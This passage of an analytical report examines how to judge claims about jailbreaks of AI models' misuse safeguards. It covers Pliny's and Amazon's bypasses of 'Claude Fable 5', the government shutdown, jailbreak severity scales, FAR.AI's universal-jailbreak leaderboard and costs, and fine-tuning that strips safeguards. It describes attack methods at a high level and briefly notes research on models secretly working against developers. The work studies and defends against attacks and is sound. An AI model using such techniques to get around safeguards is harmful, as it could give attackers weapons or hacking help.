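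None of this justifies permanent silence about a problem the company has fixed. Anthropic's own program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that looser terms are workable. Anyone can submit without an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies, though the program doesn't pay submitters or cover biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs that allow a general description after a fix, published grading criteria with an independent appeal, and eventually a central body, like the one software security has had since 1988, that receives reports and alerts every affected company.

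### Government testers and embedded evaluators

Governments can test without relying on fees from developers. Britain has AISI, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI's predecessor drafted NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which gives developers voluntary guidance. The public can learn of CAISI's findings from the company it tested. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed. The flaws could have let an attacker hijack another person's session. Finding them shows that CAISI's testers can detect serious problems, but it is little evidence of how well misuse safeguards work.

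In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access like an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly matched the pledge. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent evaluation but doesn't set out how the reviews should work.

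In the negotiations that followed, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and wasn't seeking approval over whole reports. Terms like these are hard to settle because the same detail can be both a trade secret and the evidence for a risk.

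On November 16, OpenAI announced its first four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most detailed. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions, including of the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which is valuable because readers will at least know where information is missing.

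Other terms restrict the assessors more. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's scope is narrower than METR proposed, and OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, concluded that the arrangement isn't truly independent. Mowshowitz welcomed the work and the choice of assessors but said the access was nothing like an employee's. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

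For judging a claim about misuse, the subject of these assessments matters more than their terms. OpenAI says the initial ones focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. That is important work, but it doesn't test whether a customer can jailbreak the product on sale.

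## What a public jailbreak after launch shows

Once a model is on sale, anyone can attack it and publish the result. Often the result is a screenshot of a forbidden answer and an announcement that the safeguards have failed. Five questions help a reader decide how much such a report shows:

1. Was it the product as sold? In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, for example, participants beat a test system, so the result didn't show what a customer could get out of Claude.
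2. Did it defeat the safeguard that the claim was about? Someone can get past a model's own refusals without getting past the classifiers.
3. How broad was it? An answer to one question is much less useful to an attacker than a method that works on most requests.
4. What uplift did it give? The answer has to take an attacker further than a search engine or another model would.
5. Who gains from the report? A firm that sells testing benefits when people worry about jailbreaks, and a developer benefits when they don't.

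People with an interest can still be right, so the last question mainly tells a reader which parts of a report to check first.

### Pliny's screenshots

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. That week a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" it. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and published what was supposedly the model's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

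Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that Pliny had got past the model's refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but not the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. Anthropic reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had got dangerous material past the safeguards.

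The argument about classifiers is sound for the harms they cover, but the launch post doesn't list explosives or psychological manipulation among those harms. Protection on those two topics probably depends much more on the model's refusals, so getting past the refusals matters more there.

The argument that the information was already public is weaker. A model can give uplift by assembling public facts quickly, as GAO thought the chatbots in its test had done. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's judgment that the answers were harmless without seeing them in full. The system prompt is the easiest part to dismiss, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

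Pliny's posts are reasonable evidence that Fable 5's refusals can fail. Anthropic never denied that they can, and the posts don't contradict anything the company said about its classifiers.

### Amazon's report and the shutdown

While Anthropic was disputing Pliny's claim, a more consequential report was reaching Washington. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on Thursday, June 11, according to Politico's reporting, summarised in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

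Amazon is unlikely to have exaggerated for commercial gain. It is a major investor in Anthropic, hosts its models and sells access to them, so a shutdown would cost it money. A source also told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. None of this shows that the problem was severe.

Officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, The Wall Street Journal reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei reportedly argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a universal jailbreak. But a source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly had 90 minutes to remove the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the 90-minute deadline came at the end of a day of talks that dealt only with the bypass.

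Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

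### The government's reasons

Officials and the press gave several explanations, and only some of them concern safeguards.

*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be accurate if the letter, without offering evidence, named a danger that the law allows him to act on.

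Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique. It was unclear how they had reached that conclusion, and nobody has published evidence for it. An Anthropic spokesperson said White House officials had never raised Chinese access in their talks, and that the company blocks access from inside China. If the suspicion was right, it would be the most serious fact in the case, because a real attacker would have had the technique.

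A senior administration official gave Fox Business a third reason for the order. In the official's view, Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing the vulnerability had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). On this account, the order was mostly a response to how Anthropic behaved when officials called, so it is weak evidence of how well the company's classifiers worked.

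The Fable 5 jailbreak can't explain the whole order, because the order also covered Mythos 5. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, and getting around Fable 5's classifiers gave outsiders no access to it. A fear of foreign access would better explain why the order covered both models.

The government had also tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters. The government and Anthropic were already on bad terms because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The reporting doesn't establish that the order was retaliation, though that history could support such a reading.

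### What the technique unlocked

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It reported that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had. All eight other models it tested could also produce the same demonstration of the one exploit. Five of the eight were Anthropic's own, but Kimi K2.7 is openly available, so producing the demonstration did not require access to Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" and had unblocked only routine defensive work.

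This comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little, but weaker evidence about how much the technique could give them. Suppose Fable 5 could find 100 flaws in a large program and Opus 4.8 could find 60 of them. If Amazon's examples all came from those 60, the comparison would show no uplift, even if the technique could also unlock the other 40. A direct test would use the technique on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find, but Anthropic's post doesn't describe one.

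Whether Amazon beat a safeguard depends on what the safeguard was for. In early July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into systems, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
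| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, investigating incidents | Allow |

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found belong in the low-risk row, which supports Anthropic's description of the bypass as an intrusion into the safety margin. The exploit is harder to place there, because Anthropic lists writing exploits as high-risk and makes no exception for exploits that other models can write. By that list, the technique seems to have got one request past a classifier that should have stopped it, although the result gave an attacker nothing new. The list describes how Anthropic meant the classifiers to behave after the model's return, so the rules in June may have been different.

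Amazon reported its bypass two days after launch, although Anthropic had written in the system card that it expected the cyber safeguards to hold up for several days against top experts. The bypass contradicts this only if "hold up" included preventing narrow bypasses and Amazon's team started at launch.

### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles later variations of the technique. Someone who keeps trying may also get past the classifier, so it matters whether Anthropic is right that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

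The fix made the product worse for honest users, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right that the original bypass gave no uplift, the gap it closed hardly mattered. Closing it may still have been sensible with the government waiting for a response.

Anthropic wrote that researchers at the government's CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the new safeguards and described them as "extraordinarily strong". This made Anthropic's summary of the government's view look almost like a quotation from the government. The article also left out the old safeguards, which were in place when the government issued its order. If CAISI's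 researchers thought those were extraordinarily strong too, that is a reason not to treat the shutdown as proof that the old safeguards had failed.

On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after a Commerce Department review of the national security concerns. Fable 5 returned the next day. Lifting the controls doesn't show whether officials had decided that the bypass was minor or that the new classifier had fixed a serious one.

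### What outsiders made of it

Most independent commentators thought the government had overreacted. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The software developer Simon Willison introduced Anthropic's statement on his blog with "Well this is nuts" (Willison, 2026). Techzine called the jailbreak minor "at most", but admitted it knew very little about the specifics (*As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*).

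The signatories' view that this was ordinary work deserves weight, because they knew their field and security professionals look for software flaws every day. But they signed two days after the order, when Anthropic was the main public source on what the technique did. Some may also have wanted their access back.

The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out an irony in Anthropic's position. The company had spent months warning that Mythos-class models were dangerously good at hacking, and now had to argue that models already on the market could do the same things. Anthropic can answer that its warnings were about the model without safeguards, while the comparison was about one bypass of the protected version. A government official who had read only the warnings could still reasonably have seen any bypass as an emergency.

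Anthropic's broader objection was that a policy of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to everyone. That is probably true, but it is also a reason for developers to say at launch, where officials will read it, that they expect narrow jailbreaks.

### Other breaks, including reports from firms that sell testing

Four days after the shutdown, 0DIN published its own results for Fable 5. The company pays people who find jailbreaks and sells a scanner that checks models for known ones. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalogue worked on Fable 5 on launch day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall treats 11 as a minimum because the shutdown cut the testing short.

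The post is obviously commercial and advertises the scanner, but Hall also credits Anthropic with the improvement, which a firm trying only to frighten customers might have left out. The post's weakness is that Hall doesn't say what the 11 jailbreaks produced or which model answered. Fable 5 passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, where 91 of 0DIN's jailbreaks worked, so some of the 11 answers could have come from that model. Hall also blames Pliny's viral jailbreak for the government's order, but Anthropic and the press accounts trace the order to Amazon.

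The fall from 91 to 11 is the most useful result in the post, but it measures resistance to old attacks. Developers can train their safeguards on jailbreaks that have already circulated, so results against those jailbreaks can improve greatly even if new techniques work as well as ever.

A firm that sells tests can still publish useful public results. Gray Swan, for example, says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica. It also promises to publish every result on its tracker, which reduces the worry that readers see only the failures. Such selective reporting is hard to rule out when a firm announces a single jailbreak.

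The universal jailbreak that Rich Barton-Cooper reported to xAI in October 2025 looks much worse than anything published about Fable 5 in June, because he says it produced guidance on a chemical weapon. Anyone using it would get answers to far more than one in 20 restricted requests, which is xAI's limit, but that breached the standard only if xAI's test requests included attacks.

In July 2026 FAR.AI spent $58 developing an attack that got harmful information from xAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain it tested. An attack for hacking alone cost $24. Some of the working jailbreaks used parts anyone could find on public forums, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 after its return, and estimated that if one exists, an attacker would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to develop it. This is the best independent support for Anthropic's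 position that the June breaks were narrow, although FAR.AI tested the version with the extra classifier.

| Report | What it contradicts | What it leaves standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pliny on Fable 5 | A belief that the model always refuses | Anthropic's claims about its classifiers |
| Amazon on Fable 5 | A belief that the cyber classifiers catch everything they target | The claim that no one had found a universal jailbreak |
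| Hall on Fable 5 | A belief that old jailbreaks no longer work on new models | Any claim about how much an attacker would gain |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave on xAI | A belief that skilled people can't get chemical weapons help from its model | A low rate of answers to plain requests |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* on Grok 4.5 | A belief that breaking the model takes money or rare skill | Any claim about how useful the answers were |

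Reports of real attackers are more worrying than any of these. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak chatbots for help with weapons and attack plans, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in hacking. The reports show that dangerous people, not only hobbyists, are trying to jailbreak chatbots. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say which models or versions were involved, so the reports can't show that a specific developer's safeguards fell short of what it promised.

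### How Anthropic's severity scale works

In June, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to measure how severe Amazon's finding was. Software security has long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws so that companies know what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any security problem that will never be fully solved needs a standard measure of severity, and that AI developers are learning in months what the security industry took two decades to learn.

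Anthropic published a draft in July, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It calls the result the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, goes to expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
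- Breadth, meaning how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization, meaning how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

Capability gain is how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak could give an expert something useful and still take weeks of prompting. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If the model lists 50 supposed flaws and only three are real, the gain is lower because the attacker needs expertise to find the three.

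The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a minimum level. The assessor can raise that level, for example if the model revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is available soon. If the capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops at CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been.

Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's technique would score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, however easy it was to use. If the government had believed that only Fable 5 could produce those answers, the same technique would have scored higher on every reading. The scale would therefore have helped the two sides see that they disagreed about one measurable thing, whether only Fable 5 could produce those answers. But it wouldn't have produced the measurement by Friday evening, so officials would still have had to trust Anthropic's comparison or run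 their own in a day.

### The same behaviour, scored at different times

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers through a widely used piece of logging software.

If someone had jailbroken a model into finding Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would be well above zero. If the technique found only that flaw, breadth would score 0, which would hold the total down. An assessor could then raise the final level, because Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

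If someone jailbreaks a model today and the model finds the same flaw, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops there. The model has done the same thing in both cases, and only the other tools available have changed.

This is a sensible way to measure uplift, but people could easily misread the zero. It means that the jailbroken model added nothing to what the attacker could already do. An attacker who finds an unpatched server can still do great damage with Log4Shell. A classifier that should have blocked the request but didn't has also still failed, even if its failure gave the attacker no uplift.

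A CJS score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. Without them, a company could quote a zero from 2026 as a measure of its safeguards' performance, when the score might reflect only how good other models had become.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* called Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" to it, but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the new version. The FMF framework also covers only hacking and uses four ratings: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery.

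The first two ratings measure how serious a jailbreak is, and the other two measure how likely someone is to use it. Each goes from zero to three, and together they produce a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the final rating, so a widely known, easy technique can't get a high rating if it gives attackers nothing new. For example, jailbreaking a model to knock a website offline adds little, because attackers can already buy that service on the black market. The rating could be higher if the model did the job better than the services for sale.

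| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | FMF version 1.0, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Attack abilities similar to those of the model with no safeguards |
| Zero capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Developers handle the flaw under their usual policies and security ratings |
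| Lowest breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for one action or target |
| Status | Early draft, open to feedback | Open to comments until December 21, 2026, and not yet for use |

The FMF's and Anthropic's top scores for capability gain could lead to different ratings of the same jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak restores all of a model's hacking ability, but the model is only slightly better at hacking than free alternatives. It would score a three on a literal reading of the FMF's wording, but well below the top on Anthropic's scale. Assessors would have to decide whether the full recovery or the small advantage matters more.

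The FMF's highest score for scope also requires less breadth than the word "universal" suggests. A technique gets a three if it works, without a redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. A developer could truthfully report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak even after receiving a jailbreak with the maximum score for scope.

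### Developers wrote the scale

Meserole (2026), the FMF's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that the FMF is an industry-supported nonprofit with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those firms sell the models that the framework would be used to judge. Techzine complained that Anthropic was "not-so-quietly bidding to author a rulebook" for the whole industry with its earlier draft.

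A developer's self-interest could do the most harm in its choice of comparison tools. A developer that compares a jailbreak with the best models on the market will find less capability gain than one that compares it with a search engine. The comparison can also include the developer's own products, as it did in June with five Claude models. Each new release then raises the baseline, so a jailbreak that would have been alarming last year becomes routine partly because of the developer's own releases.

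Someone also has to compare the jailbreak with existing tools, and on both scales a single judgment that those tools can do the same can remove it from serious consideration. Developers face the same temptation in making this judgment as in grading bug bounty submissions. Anthropic's rule that assessors may raise a level but not lower it gives some protection against pressure from executives, but none against an initial rating mistakenly set at zero.

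The companies have good reasons to be involved. They see more jailbreaks than anyone else, they can run the model without its safeguards, and a scale they refused to use would be useless. A published scale is also easier to criticise than the private grading it could replace. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft, although they object to developers marking their own work. An outside grader could resolve that objection without changing the scale.

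An outside grader could easily check some results. If a developer says that a widely available model can match a jailbreak, anyone with access to that model and the jailbreak's output can test the claim. Checking a positive score is much harder, because the grader needs the jailbreak and an expert to judge how much help it gave. Checking would be harder still in biology, since nobody can safely publish the dangerous answers or finish the experiment to see whether they were right. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend the work on severity to other catastrophic risks, which neither scale covers yet.

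## Safeguards at one developer and risk across all models

Both severity scales rate a jailbreak low if attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a working safeguard reduces risk less if attackers have other sources of help. If Claude Fable 5 refuses someone, they can try Grok or Gemini, or download a model and remove its refusals. Even if all of Anthropic's claims about Fable 5 are true, an official would be wrong to conclude from them that AI-assisted hacking is under control.

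### What one developer's safeguards remove

Suppose model A gives an attacker 10 units of uplift, measured against having no AI model at all, and the best unguarded alternative, model B, gives 7. Perfect safeguards on A send the attacker to B, so they remove 3 units. Weaker safeguards on A can remove just as much:

| Uplift that A's safeguards let through | Model the attacker uses | Uplift removed |
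| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (no safeguards) | A | 0 |
| 8 | A | 2 |
| 5 | B | 3 |
| 0 (perfect safeguards) | B | 3 |

Once A lets through less than 7, tightening its safeguards further makes no difference to this attacker. Any further reduction has to come from model B's developer.

Removing 3 units can still prevent an attack entirely, because an attacker left with 7 units fails if the attack needs 8. Some attackers also won't switch. If 40 in 100 give up when A refuses them and the other 60 move to B, the average attacker keeps 4.2 units, so A's safeguards remove 5.8.

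But an attacker can use both models at once, as Trajectory Labs' testers did with Fable 5.1 and a less capable model. If a combination like that gave someone 9 units, A's safeguards would remove only 1 unit.

The number of attackers who switch models after a refusal is hard to know. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Leaderboard* that terrorists refused by one model could "shop around" for another. They cite research by Antonia Juelich at the University of Cambridge, who found evidence that Boko Haram members in northeast Nigeria had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. This doesn't show that a refusal led anyone to switch chatbots, but a group that already uses six loses little when one refuses.

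### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In the summer of 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 jailbreaks against Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They started with 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources, which combine in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 of the jailbreaks at random, and one experienced tester built the other 500 by hand.

The attacks covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. FAR.AI prepared 72 harmful requests for each domain. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI screened the attacks in stages. For a given model and domain, an attack had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then 12 of 24, and finally 54 of 72 (75%). An attack that passed the final stage counted as a universal jailbreak.

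| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost per random find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

Of the attacks the expert put together, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

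Cisco's researchers had found a similar spread earlier in the year, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). They tested 15 closed models with attacks over several messages, which succeeded 88% of the time against one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, 73% against Gemini 3 Pro and 11% to 16% against Claude models. Turning on the Grok model's reasoning mode roughly halved the success rate. Attackers can choose the setting as well as the model, so the weakest available setting matters most.

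Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate in Cisco's test, about 8%. Strong safeguards on a model that attackers would not have chosen anyway remove very little uplift, so a ranking of safeguards can't be used to judge total risk without also considering what each model can do.

### What the costs and the zeros mean

The technical report doesn't support the claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked "across every domain we tested". The $58 is an average, calculated by dividing the total spent on random attacks by the 63 that succeeded. Each of those had to work in only one domain. In biology, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

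An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but needs to be sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding and confirming one would cost $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. The $206 estimate is for hacking on Grok, for which the announcement gave an average of $24. These sums are still small, but they are fairer to compare with the $14,200 for Fable 5. On that basis, a universal jailbreak for hacking would cost at least 69 times as much to find on Fable 5 as on Grok 4.5.

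FAR.AI derives the $14,200 figure from the same rule that gives the 3/T limit for a search that finds nothing, so it reflects how long the testers looked and how much each attempt cost. Every model and domain where they found nothing gets the same figure, so Grok 4.5 ties with Fable 5 in biology, though their biology safeguards may be very different.

The zeros in biology are also open to doubt because FAR.AI's automated graders, which decided which answers were harmful, missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in a sample of 600 answers that people checked. If the graders missed them evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, short of the 75% it needed to pass. Ten biology jailbreaks did pass on the older Grok 4.3, so passing was possible, but the zero for Grok 4.5 is still weak evidence that it would refuse someone trying to make a biological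 weapon. The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI have better support because reviewers read 200 randomly chosen answers from two of the companies' earlier models and found no successful jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which work better against the best-defended models but cost more to run. This omission helps explain how GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks even though AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of their own tests. The dollar figures apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. The tests also didn't measure whether the answers were accurate or how much uplift they gave.

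The last limit matters most here because of how FAR.AI made its grading criteria. It took sample answers from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, and listed the harmful content they contained. An answer had to include at least half of that content to count as a success. A success on Grok therefore shows that Grok's safeguards failed, but the answer may contain nothing that DeepSeek's model hadn't already provided.

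Google DeepMind relied on a similar point in its reply. Rohin Shah, who directs its work on AGI safety and alignment, said the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is right that FAR.AI didn't measure severity, but he doesn't explain why hundreds of attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro and failed against two rival models.

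### A minimal standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the results. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered attack of the kinds FAR.AI tested should reliably get a model to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that developers can meet the standard with publicly described defenses that several companies already use in their products. These defenses include classifiers and monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activity.

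FAR.AI doesn't treat passing the standard as proof of security, since the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and other kinds of harm. A failure is more informative because it shows that someone can break the model with methods that competitors already defend against, so the developer can't blame the limits of the technology. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

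FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, but in November 2026 its announcement still carried the July results. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all released newer models, so the July ranking is a poor guide to which products are weakest now. Gray Swan's tracker, which compares the chemical and biological misuse safeguards of 54 models, has more recent figures. Gray Swan puts the chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's biological safeguards in one attempt at 6.2%. That figure can't show whether Google fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found, because FAR.AI looked for reusable attacks and Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

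### Open-weight models

Model B in the arithmetic could be a closed model with weak safeguards, such as Grok 4.5, whose developer can still improve them. If it is an open-weight model, nobody can improve its safeguards, and a shared attack keeps working indefinitely, as *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out.

In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tested how easily users can remove safeguards by giving four models a small amount of extra training on harmful examples. The models were an open-weight version of DeepSeek R1 and three closed models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could train further through the developers' own services. Before the extra training, the models refused almost all harmful requests, and none scored above 6% on a scale of how harmful their answers were. Afterwards, all four scored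 over 80%.

The closed models failed partly because their developers hadn't filtered the models' answers. Murphy and colleagues thought a simple filter would have stopped their attack, and developers may have added one since. Murphy and colleagues recommend judging every model that users can retrain as if its safeguards didn't exist. In the arithmetic, B's 7 units should therefore cover everything the model can do, however often the released version refuses.

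The size of the capability gap between open-weight and closed models therefore matters. In July, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a company that sells security products, scored models on capability and security. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51.1% on capability, within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8. On security it scored 46.58, compared with 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.3, a closed model, scored only 16.25 on security, so open-weight models aren't always the easiest to break as released.

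If F5 Labs' capability score is a reasonable measure, an attacker whose requests Fable 5 passed to Opus 4.8 in June got a model not much better than an open-weight model they could have downloaded. That supports Anthropic's choice of fallback. It also suggests that safeguards on Opus 4.8 remove much less uplift than they did when no open-weight model was close to it in capability.

A general capability score is only a rough guide to dangerous capabilities, because a model can trail the leading one by a few points overall and by much more at virology or writing exploits. The most useful estimate would be how many months open-weight models take to match a leading model at a specific dangerous task.

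Suppose that lag is six months, and B's ability rises steadily from 7 to 10 over that time. Perfect safeguards on A then remove 3 units on the first day, 1.5 after three months and none after six. The safeguards contribute those six months to what AISI calls the adaptation buffer.

### When another model already gives the same help

Developers sometimes make the marginal-risk argument, which holds that releasing a model adds little risk because other models already offer the same help. The argument is strongest when the attackers in question can get and use an alternative that helps as much with the specific harm and that nobody can withdraw. The open-weight Kimi K2.7 also found the flaws in Amazon's report, and for those flaws it comes close to meeting all of these conditions. If Fable 5 had refused to find them, it would have inconvenienced the people trying to fix them without keeping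 anything from an attacker.

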